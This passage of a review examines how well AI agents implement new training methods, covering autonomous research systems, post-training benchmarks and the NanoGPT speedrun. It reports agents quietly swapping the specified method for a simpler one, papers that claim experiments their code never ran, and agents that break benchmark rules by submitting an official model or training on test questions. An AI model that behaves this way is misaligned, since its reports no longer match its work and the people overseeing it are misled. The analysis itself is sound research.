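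He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the models' initial preference for changing the optimizer and step size, which the loop reinforces by keeping edits that raise the score. Bad code could still contribute, because part of their evidence covers only accepted edits, which never include edits that crash. A simple change to the selection of proposals, favoring rarer kinds of edit and rejecting near-repeats, reduced the drop in the number of kinds during a run from 68% to 28%. The score improved almost as much as before. The same language model could evidently write working code for a wider range of changes than it had been choosing.

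Much of the improvement also failed to carry over to other tests. In the GPT-2 task, the loop reduced the loss by 0.142 on the data it was optimizing, but by only 0.058 on held-out data. A control that picked edits at random from a fixed list reduced the first loss by 0.073, and 78% of that, or about 0.057, carried over. The loop's improvement was therefore about twice the control's on the data it was optimizing, but practically the same on held-out data. This matters for the original experiment because Si and colleagues did not test whether their recipes work on other data or at larger scales.

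*REI* (2026) describes a similar loss of variety when reinforcement learning trains a model to propose improvements to recommender systems. A change to the loss function can raise the score quickly, while a new way of modeling users may raise it less at first but more after further work. Training on immediate scores favors the change to the loss function, even if the code for both ideas runs correctly.

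Another study changes how the reward treats time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to improve machine learning programs. They replaced the usual reward r with

$$\tilde r=r-\rho\,\delta,$$

where δ is the time the program took and ρ is an estimate of how much reward a good program earns per unit of time. With the same time budget, their method earned 85.7% more reward than ordinary reinforcement learning on a nanoGPT task.

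Tian and Yang wanted to save time, but this formula would also make the penalty for early crashes much smaller. In the nanoGPT task of Si and colleagues, a baseline run gets a reward of 0.307 in 25 minutes, or about 0.012 per minute. If ρ is set to that rate, a run that matches the baseline gets a reward of zero, a crash after one minute gets −0.012, and the best recipe gets 0.011. Relative to the baseline, an early crash would then lose about as much reward as the best recipe gains, instead of 27 times as much. A program that crashed at the end of training would still lose as much as before.

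Some studies with stronger agents don't let them write new training code. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol improve language models over five rounds of fine-tuning. They choose the data, the starting model and a few settings such as the step size, but the rest of the training program is fixed. This tests their judgment about training, but not whether they can build a new method.

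The original ideas could be used for a cheaper test of the coding limit, because Si and colleagues released both tasks and the records of their runs. Someone could give the failed ideas to a coding agent from late 2026, let it debug its programs, and check by hand that the code does what each idea describes. If many of the ideas then ran but none beat the recipes from the original search, the implementer's failures would have made little difference to that search's results.

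## Agents given a whole research project

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the implementer never saw why its programs crashed. An agent in charge of a whole project can read the error, change the code and try again for hours, so it is much more likely to produce a program that runs. However, the easiest way to fix a difficult program is often to simplify what it does.

### Four attempts to produce a paper

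*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models produce a machine learning paper with little human help. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combined two published papers into a new idea and planned the experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote the programs and ran them on Modal, a cloud computing service. Three of the four projects failed during implementation or evaluation.

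One of the failed projects concerned world models, which are networks that learn to predict what will happen in an environment so that an agent can plan before it acts. The project aimed to combine STORM, a world model that allows for chance events, with differentiable tree search, a planner that looks ahead through a tree of possible actions. Gradients can pass through the whole search, so a bad plan also helps correct the world model. The original planner assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so an agent using it on slippery ice might walk too close to a pit. The combined method would account for the small chance of a fall. An author of one of the source papers considered this a real gap in the research but warned that the method would be hard to implement and debug.

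Claude Code's first version simplified how the world model's state changes during planning. The simplified mathematics was wrong, and the program crashed because its matrix dimensions didn't match. The next problem was that the planner could handle only one state at a time, but the training loop gave it a whole batch. This multiplied the work by the batch size, and after an hour the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps.

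At that speed, the full run would have taken more than 100 hours, but the plan allowed six hours on one GPU, and the program hit Modal's time limit. Claude Code then rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. This removed the tree search, which was half of the proposed combination. Claude Code wrote in its log that the new version was "vastly more efficient" and kept the core idea of training everything together. It could instead have rewritten the planner to process a batch at once, or reduced a search-depth setting of 50,000, which according to Trehan and Chopra added computation but no scientific value.

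A separate agent that checked the results noticed the change and called the method's name "a misnomer". It also found that even a correct implementation would have looked no better than the baseline in this test. The test used FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing ice without falling into holes, and both the new method and the baseline almost never fell in.

### Implementation drift

Trehan and Chopra use the term "implementation drift" for when an agent replaces the specified method with a simpler, more familiar one because the code becomes difficult. They saw it most clearly in long training runs, where the coding agent timed out and treated the long running time as an error to fix.

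Drift differs from the silent errors in earlier sections because the agent knows about the change and may record it in its log. But people who don't read the log will still treat the result as a test of the original idea. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two examples from AI Scientist-v2, a research system from Sakana AI. One paper by the system described a simulation with MadGraph and Pythia, two particle physics programs, but the code had fitted a simple formula to data it generated itself. Another described a quantum computing experiment with simulated noise, but the code used a different library and simulated no noise.

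Trehan and Chopra's agents also tended to use familiar software, even when instructed to use something else. In a project on AI players that cooperate in the card game Hanabi, the model kept choosing a game library that its developers no longer maintained. When an unrelated error occurred, it wrongly attributed the error to the correct library and switched back to the old one. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the training data, in which the popular choice appears most often. If they are right, agents are especially likely to fall back on the standard method when implementing a new training procedure, since the training data contains many examples of the standard method and none of the new one.

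The third failed project tested a new loss function. World models often learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel, which forces them to store details that don't matter for the task. The new loss instead compared a vision-language model's representations of the images. The baseline, Dreamer, was written in TensorFlow, an older alternative to PyTorch. Because the instructions mentioned modern practices, the agent rewrote all of Dreamer in PyTorch and introduced several errors. The network that estimates future reward received zeros instead of real rewards. The agent also put a call to `.detach()`, which makes PyTorch treat a quantity as a constant, between the new loss and the network it was supposed to train. This blocked the gradient, so the loss could not train that network. The rewritten baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless.

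The fourth project succeeded, and it did not require training a model. The agents tested whether inconsistent answers reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. When the first results were negative, they turned the project into a study of why the method fails. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea because it seemed easier to implement than the others, and they say they put feasibility ahead of novelty. Their choice narrowed the system's search much as an ideator narrows its own search when it learns to avoid crashes.

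Four cases can show how drift happens but not how often. The models date from 2025, and some of the pressure to simplify came from the tools. Modal cut off long runs, and the Hanabi project had to fit all its code into one file. People also ended most of the failed experiments before the agents could revise them, and some might have recovered otherwise.

### The AI Scientist

An agent is less likely to break a baseline if it starts from one that works. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version of Sakana AI's research system, which started this way. For each area of research, people gave it a template, a small program that trains a standard model. One template trained a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to produce simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trained a small language model. The third was for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a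 general rule long after it has memorized its training examples.

A language model proposed changes to the template and searched the literature to check that they were new. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, then edited the program. If an experiment crashed, Aider received the error message and could try up to four more times, according to a later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). The system then wrote a paper about the results, and a language model reviewed it.

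The table shows how many of the ideas that passed the novelty check produced a completed experiment. The reviewer's scores go up to 10, and a 6 is a weak recommendation to accept.

| Model | Diffusion | Language models | Grokking | Average review scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 38 of 49 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 47 | 3.4 to 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 41 | 30 of 44 | 22 of 51 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
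| DeepSeek Coder | 32 of 42 | 23 of 37 | 38 of 46 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 of 31 | 21 of 41 | 30 of 36 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

Overall, 62% of the ideas led to a completed experiment. Llama completed experiments for 67% of its ideas and Sonnet for 57%, but Llama's papers got the lowest scores and Sonnet's the highest. Each model worked on its own ideas, so Llama may have completed more because its ideas were easier. According to the 2024 paper, the system's promising ideas were "often too challenging for it to implement", and incorrect implementations could be hard to catch.

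One such error appears in the project that the paper examines most closely. The project gave a diffusion model two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and the second was meant to work on an enlarged version of the input. The code enlarges the input from two numbers to four but uses only the first two. The new model still beat the baseline on some of the shapes. The Sakana team suspects this was because the two branches could specialize, which is not quite the reason the generated paper gave.

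Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found similar problems in an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They gave the system a template for recommending movies and used GPT-4o as the model. Five of 12 ideas failed because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through the same faulty versions. In the seven projects that ran, the first round of edits made the program 8% longer on average, and each later round added less than 2%. Length is a poor measure of originality, but even small edits contained errors. In one project, the program was supposed to try splitting the data into two to five parts, but it always used two. The system also failed to rerun the baseline, then presented the new method as more accurate, although the method could only save computing time.

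The later version no longer needs a template. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the first program, and a tree search develops it, with each branch holding a modified program. The system keeps refining the programs that work. It marks those that crash as buggy and may return later to fix them. The system first looks for a working prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which matter.

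The Sakana team submitted three papers from this version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team had chosen the three papers partly by checking that the code implemented the idea correctly, so the result doesn't show how often the system gets the code right without help. Yamada and colleagues still list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

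### Giving the agent a proven idea

MLRC-Bench (2025) took research problems from competitions and gave agents five hours for each. If an agent fails at a whole project, the cause could be a poor idea or poor execution, and a later benchmark, ResearchGym, offers a way to tell which. Garikaparthi and colleagues built it from five 2025 conference papers, whose solutions the models were less likely to know. They removed each paper's new method, left the baselines in place, and gave an agent based on GPT-5 up to 12 hours on one GPU to beat those baselines.

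The agent beat the strongest baseline in only one of 15 runs. That run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, also did better than the original paper on one measure (0.589 against 0.463) but worse on another (0.525 against 0.602).

Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the core idea of each missing method, without code or settings. None of these runs beat the baseline either, so the team concluded that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. The hints seemed to help somewhat. On average, the agent reached 53% of the original papers' results with a hint and 39% without, but with so few runs the difference may be chance. Execution here includes running experiments as well as writing code. On one task, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but ran out of time after five of ten experiments.

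The clearest coding failure came on a task about replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse in training. The missing method trains a diffusion model to generate additional experience. With the hint, the agent described this method correctly in its plan, but the generator it wrote never produced any data. Training continued with an empty buffer of generated experience and ended with an average return of 71, compared with about 3,400 for the baseline and 4,100 for the original method.

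Agents also had trouble judging whether a long run was working. One agent checked a stalled job more than 55 times without noticing that the log had stopped changing. Another canceled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. The world-model project failed partly because Claude Code reacted to a slow run by changing the method.

Without hints, the agents kept returning to similar ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on a task where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Every run combined small trainable additions to the network with a penalty for changing important weights, although the agents gave their methods different names. The range of ideas narrowed without any training on rewards, as it did in the loops that He and colleagues studied. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that the baselines in the supplied code often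 influenced the first idea, which the agents then only adjusted.

### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which simply continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no starting code and can choose any training method. The four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, writing, health advice and function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program.

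In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The companies' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, and the unmodified base models averaged 7.5%. Comparing the agents with the 7.5% baseline overstates their success, because the base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models the expected format.

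In three cases, an agent's model beat the official one. On function calling, agents reached 89% with Google's Gemma-3-4B, against 67% for the official version, and 91% with SmolLM3-3B, against 84%. On a science test, Gemma-3-4B reached 33%, against 31%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could train for a single test while the companies needed models that do many things well. The 89% needs particular caution because it came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which trained on the function-calling test's own questions with three of the four base models in its ten-hour runs. An automatic judge checked for such violations and gave offending runs the base model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed, but the judge could miss violations.

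Some agents broke the rules when training went badly. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work and said so in a code comment. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After hours of garbled results, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. In both cases, as in implementation drift, the agent switched to an easier method after the intended one failed.

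### The methods agents chose

Rank and colleagues read the training scripts to see which methods the agents had used. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and used ready-made training classes from standard libraries. The agents used one reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which only Claude models tried. Sonnet 4.6 used it on 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. One agent tried DPO once. Rank and colleagues mention no new loss function or update rule.

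The agents revised their programs, but they mostly changed the data, the format and the settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) improved the results by giving agents less freedom. The system requires the agent to use one standard training library, LlamaFactory, forbids it to write its own training loop, and sets rules for preparing data, running tests and keeping records. With GPT-5.4, this raised the average PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9%. That gain is not large compared with the variation between repeated runs, but a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained twice as much, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

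The training rules seem to account for much of the benefit. On the tasks that used the base model Qwen3-4B, removing only those rules lowered the score from 32.6% to 20.2%. Training commands failed about as often, but test commands failed more often because the agent no longer saved its models in consistent places. It also tested only 58 trained models instead of 111. Keeping the training code fixed so left the agent more time to experiment with everything else, but it also ruled out any new training loop.

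*TrainExplorer* describes the opposite approach. Before training starts, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers and lists possible methods for preparing data and training the model. The system then changed its overall strategy at a rate of 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. When both used the language model GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench and Claude Code scored 31.7%. In a smaller test with one base model, removing the planning step lowered the system's score from 37.8% to 32.5%.

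| Agent | Language model | Reported in | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 26.9% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | November 2026 | 32.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 39.0% |
| Official models | – | – | 51.1% |

The November comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents probably score higher. Progress has been uneven across the tests. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 94.4% on function calling, compared with 85.0% for the official versions. On competition mathematics, they averaged 7.5%, while the official versions averaged 29.2%.

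### Why agents choose standard methods

An agent that uses supervised fine-tuning every time may be unable to write the code for any other training method. It may also be avoiding riskier methods because, with only ten hours, it might not have time to recover if one failed, or it may have picked the best method for the task.

Supervised fine-tuning was probably often the right choice. The base models did badly partly because they answered in the wrong format, and training them to imitate correct examples is a quick way to fix that. More ambitious methods seldom helped when agents tried them. Yu and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods led to an improvement in 1 of 35 cases, while choosing data that resembled the test did so in 8 of 26. Sonnet 4.6, which used GRPO most often, scored only 16.4% overall, although it is also a weaker model than Opus 4.6. These results don't show that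 DPO and GRPO are poor methods for these tasks, since the agents may have set them up badly, but an agent that expects to set them up badly is still right to avoid them.

Time limits affected some runs. In one, Opus 4.5 started to train Gemma-3-4B on 203,178 programming examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours with only 38% of the planned steps done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a first model and then trained a better one on 30,000. Reducing the amount of data was enough in this run, whereas Claude Code replaced the method when it ran out of time in the world-model project.

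By the reasoning in the expected-value model, an agent with five hours left could reasonably prefer small, reliable gains from better data to a new method whose code might not work.

However, the five-hour limit can't fully explain why agents kept to standard methods, because many agents didn't use all the time they had. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex finished in under two hours on average. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped well before 10 hours had passed. An agent that would otherwise stop could save its best model and try something unusual in the remaining time, losing nothing if the attempt failed.

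Habit seems to be part of the explanation, at least for published methods. GLM-5.2 switched strategies more often and scored higher once TrainExplorer gave it a list of options from the literature, so it must have been able to implement some methods it wouldn't have chosen unprompted. The evidence for inability is stronger in ResearchGym and the projects of Trehan and Chopra, where the methods were less familiar and the models were older.

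PostTrainBench can't show whether an agent is able to write a new training procedure, because an agent gets no credit for originality and may score higher without it. A more direct test would specify an unfamiliar loss function for the agent to implement, allow enough time for debugging, and check the code as well as the score.

Such a test would also show when a simpler method is acceptable. In PostTrainBench, supervised fine-tuning is a legitimate answer because the agent only has to produce a good model. The world-model project was meant to test the tree search, so replacing it ended the experiment even though the program ran. The agent could still have switched to the simpler method if it had recorded the original idea as untested, so that a later system with more time or better code could try the idea again.

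## Public speed records and laboratory reports

Agents have little reason to invent anything on PostTrainBench, but the NanoGPT speedrun rewards any change that makes training faster. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can check whether the speedup came from a new setting, a new kernel or a new idea.

### Where the speed came from

Contestants in the speedrun's main track compete to reach a loss of 3.28 fastest on eight H100 GPUs. They can change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings, the kernels and how the GPUs share the work.

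METR (2026), a group that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the first 77 records with help from Claude Code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | FlashAttention-3 | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work, with large changes | Skip connections from an image network | 3.0 times |
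| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. METR also rated how non-obvious each change was. Shallow changes (such as a library upgrade or a new setting) and moderate ones (which take some expertise to adapt) together made training about 21 times faster. That leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas.

These figures understate the importance of invention, because every imported technique was originally someone else's invention. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The one early invention was Muon, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

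Record 12 shows how much a good tool can help. The contestant switched to FlexAttention soon after its release, which made training 30% faster. The switch took little new code because PyTorch's developers had already done the difficult part.

### Four records by agents

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to an AI agent together with a person. All four agents were systems that companies had built specially for research and optimization. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the training time before and after each record:

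| Record | Agent | Change | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster exchange of data between GPUs, better control of skip connections | 159.4 → 157.5 |
| 60 | Locus | One fused kernel for the loss | 106.9 → 105.9 |
| 69 | Aster | Kernels that access memory more efficiently | 92.1 → 91.68 |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum step size, and shorter texts early in training | 90.96 → 89.76 |

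Three of the four records involved kernels or code for several GPUs, the two hardest levels of programming for a new training procedure. The agents could evidently write such code, at least with some human help. But none of the four ideas was new. METR rated each as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted.

People's recent records were not very different. The agents' four records cut the time by about 1.0% each, compared with an average of 1.3% for all records from 32 to 77. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the human partners directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used.

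Station also found a silent error that people had missed for months. The compiled program had been ignoring a setting called `window_size`.

### From 86 seconds to seven

The next records were also small gains. Several moved more of the calculation into FP8, which stores each number in eight bits. The largest of these cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, partly by using FP8 for more of the backward pass and fusing several attention steps into a Triton kernel.

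Then a single record cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. It combined many changes, including a new set of optimizers, a table of 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens, and a loss calculation that uses less compute early in training. It also captured the whole training step as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay without waiting for the CPU to launch each kernel.

On October 28, 2026, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds. The run used the CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens, far more text than the model trains on.

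The hints help most with passages that recur occasionally, such as lines from *The Merchant of Venice*. On several passages that appear one to five times in the table's source text, a model's loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. A loss of 3.4 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3%, and a loss of 0.03 means about 97%.

This one idea cut the time by 83.2%, more than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. It required changing the model's input and building the table quickly, so a search confined to a loss function or an optimizer could not have found it. But the contest measures only loss, and looking up text lowers the loss even if the network itself has learned little. The result does not show whether hints would help a large model as much.

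Brunborg's list describes the changes but not who made them, so it doesn't show how many of the later records were set with help from agents.

### Agents starting from a fast program

In July 2026, METR (2026) published a more controlled test. Six models each started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and tried to improve it. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 GPUs for experiments. The models apparently had no information about the later records.

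The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the programs. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR then asked the person who maintains the speedrun which changes he would accept. The largest were:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | A shorter schedule, with a larger share of it on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
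| Opus 4.8 | A narrower attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | A running average of the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing some layers just before the model reaches the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
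| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of the training data | 0.4% | Accept, good |

GPT-5.5 froze the layers by modifying a fused backward pass to skip two large matrix multiplications. The code was difficult to write, and it worked. The maintainer rejected the submission because the method depended too closely on the exact target loss, although he considered late freezing a reasonable technique in general. The model's programming was better than its judgment about what would count as a real improvement.

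GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them combinations of a few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He liked the faster data loading best, which GPT-5.5 had found by measuring how long each part of a training step took.

METR also compared the agents' costs with those of people. It estimated the human cost of a 1% improvement at roughly $2,500, or about 16 hours of work, based on interviews and a language model's estimates. At that price, Opus 4.8 did as well as people up to a budget of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. Beyond that, people would get more for the money. These break-even budgets depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If it were only $1,000, they would fall to $120 and $160.

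Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would waste less. The two contestants it interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Once they had found an idea that worked, writing the final version was usually quick.

### The optimizer track

Another track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds, so a slow implementation doesn't put a new idea at a disadvantage and contestants don't need to write fast kernels. They can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings.

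Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 experiments on this track by two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, both fewer than the human record of 2,990. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

Both agents relied heavily on ideas that human contestants had published. Claude Code's final recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon it found in another contestant's public code. In one round, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

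Some of those ideas may have deserved a better test. The agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the step size, then abandoned it. Prime Intellect's example is SOAP, an optimizer that adjusts its steps along rotated axes instead of separately for each weight. The agents dropped SOAP in the first round, yet Claude Code's record-setting recipe used it for some weight matrices.

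Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and a baseline program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry at the time reportedly needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
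| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's early lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance. Its final lead is much larger, but Fable 5 also ran three times as long.

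In May, when GPT-5.5 could read other people's entries, it got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without them, it got down only to 3,234. It also had much less time in August, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the value of human ideas, but it fits the company's earlier conclusion that the agents needed those ideas.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models arrived at similar ideas, and that the better ones ran better experiments. The better models repeated borderline tests with different random starting points, removed parts of the recipe that no longer helped, and returned to ideas that had failed with an earlier recipe. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

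As the expected-value model predicts, the weaker models mistook their own crashes for evidence that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, a useful change to the optimizer, because its own code scaled the numbers incorrectly.

### Repairing an optimizer before rejecting it

One of Kimi K3's runs shows how an agent can tell whether a bad result comes from the idea or the code. Its first version of the SOAP optimizer ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for a recipe based on Muon. Kimi K3 then wrote a small problem with a known solution and ran its SOAP code on it. After 400 steps, SOAP had covered only 21% of the distance to the solution, while plain gradient descent had covered 99%.

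The agent found that SOAP's steps were almost at right angles to the gradient. The optimizer keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Whenever the axes changed, the code rotated both averages the same way, which is correct for the gradient but not for its square. For example, a gradient of (1, 0) has squares of (1, 0). Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.71, −0.71) and its squares are (0.5, 0.5). Rotating the old squares instead gives (0.71, −0.71), which must be wrong because a square can't be negative.

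Kimi K3 changed the code to rebuild the average of the squares after each rotation. The loss fell from 4.79 to 3.57, still well above Muon's, so the agent rejected SOAP. This was a much fairer test than the first, but the May record suggests SOAP can help when it is used for only some of the matrices.

Kimi K3 could diagnose the error because it could run its own code between training runs. The implementer in the January 2026 nanoGPT experiment could not do this, and the search would have recorded the first result as SOAP's score.

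Agents did worse in another speedrun test that Prime Intellect mentions, NanoGPT-Bench by the company Intology. With about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet access, they recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

### Autoresearch and Recursive

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small training program for agents to improve overnight. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent edits the code, trains a model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats. The person writes instructions in a text file and does not edit the Python code.

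Several dozen people then pooled the work of hundreds of agents in a project called autoresearch@home. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the company's own automated system with the results of that project and two other benchmarks:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
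| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench, average kernel score (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On the autoresearch task, Recursive's recipe reached the loss of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the best community recipe. Recursive had to remove some minor reward hacks from the community's program before comparing them. Recursive's gain on the speedrun was 2.8%, and later entries have far surpassed it. Amazon's search has since reached higher average scores than Recursive's on SOL-ExecBench's leaderboards.

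The autoresearch recipe went well beyond new settings, changing the architecture, attention layers, optimizer, schedules and compiler options, and adding terms to the loss. One of the largest gains came from giving the model a better memory for the last few tokens. Speedrun contestants had used the same kind of information since record 62, which added a learned vector for each pair of neighboring tokens and cut the time by 5.3%.

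Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer with the AdamW optimizer. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly below the community's best. The company acknowledges that its language models may already have learned many of the techniques. The result is good evidence that the system can combine methods into a working program, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

The kernel result is the clearest evidence of difficult programming, though it covers only known operations.

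### What the laboratories report

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks, reports a 69.61-fold speedup on a task where the model optimizes the training of a small language model. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's automated research test of this kind runs on CPUs. A model can therefore do well on it without writing a GPU kernel or dividing the work among many GPUs.

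The 70-fold speedup is relative to the program the model received, so it depends on how slow that program was. In the speedrun, contributors sped up the first program by a factor of 31, but Opus 4.8 could make the 78th record only about 1.5% faster. Speeding up a simple program 70-fold doesn't mean that the model could speed up Anthropic's own training code nearly as much, or that it would make research 70 times faster.

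OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6 Sol uses the main track of the speedrun, but according to Prime Intellect, the model gets a single H100 for less than a day. The test is closer to real training research because the program runs on a GPU, but it doesn't require coordinating eight chips, as the full contest does.

Anthropic has also reported on its staff's use of its models. METR cites a self-reported productivity gain of around four times, from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and an eightfold increase in merged lines of code. Merged code has become part of a shared program, so the increase is evidence of use in real work. But the count includes routine code as well as any new training methods, and METR warns that lines of code are hard to convert into research productivity. Both METR and the system card urge caution about the productivity estimates.

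In a survey described in the same card, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. They were judging the whole job, which involves more than writing training code.

### When a company limits the help

A model may also write poor training code because its developer has restricted it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced limits on how much Claude Fable 5 would help with frontier AI development. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the company as saying that safeguards would make Fable 5's help with such requests less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. The company also said that Fable 5 would not hand these requests to a different model.

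Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison objected that they would be silent. A researcher who received bad code would not know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and an automated system would attribute the bad result to the idea being tested. Even a comparison of two implementers could be misleading if one was under a hidden restriction.

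Anthropic walked back the policy after researchers protested widely. Two months later, Fable 5 achieved the best result of the 18 models in Prime Intellect's optimizer test. Any limits still in force did not stop it from improving the training of a 124-million-weight model, although Anthropic may never have meant to restrict work at that scale.

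## Whether coding is still the tightest limit

Even if a model could write any program on request, research would still need ideas worth testing, GPUs to run the experiments, and measurements good enough to show which ideas worked. The tightest limit is the one whose removal would speed up research most, which may not be the task that takes up most of a researcher's day.

### What researchers say

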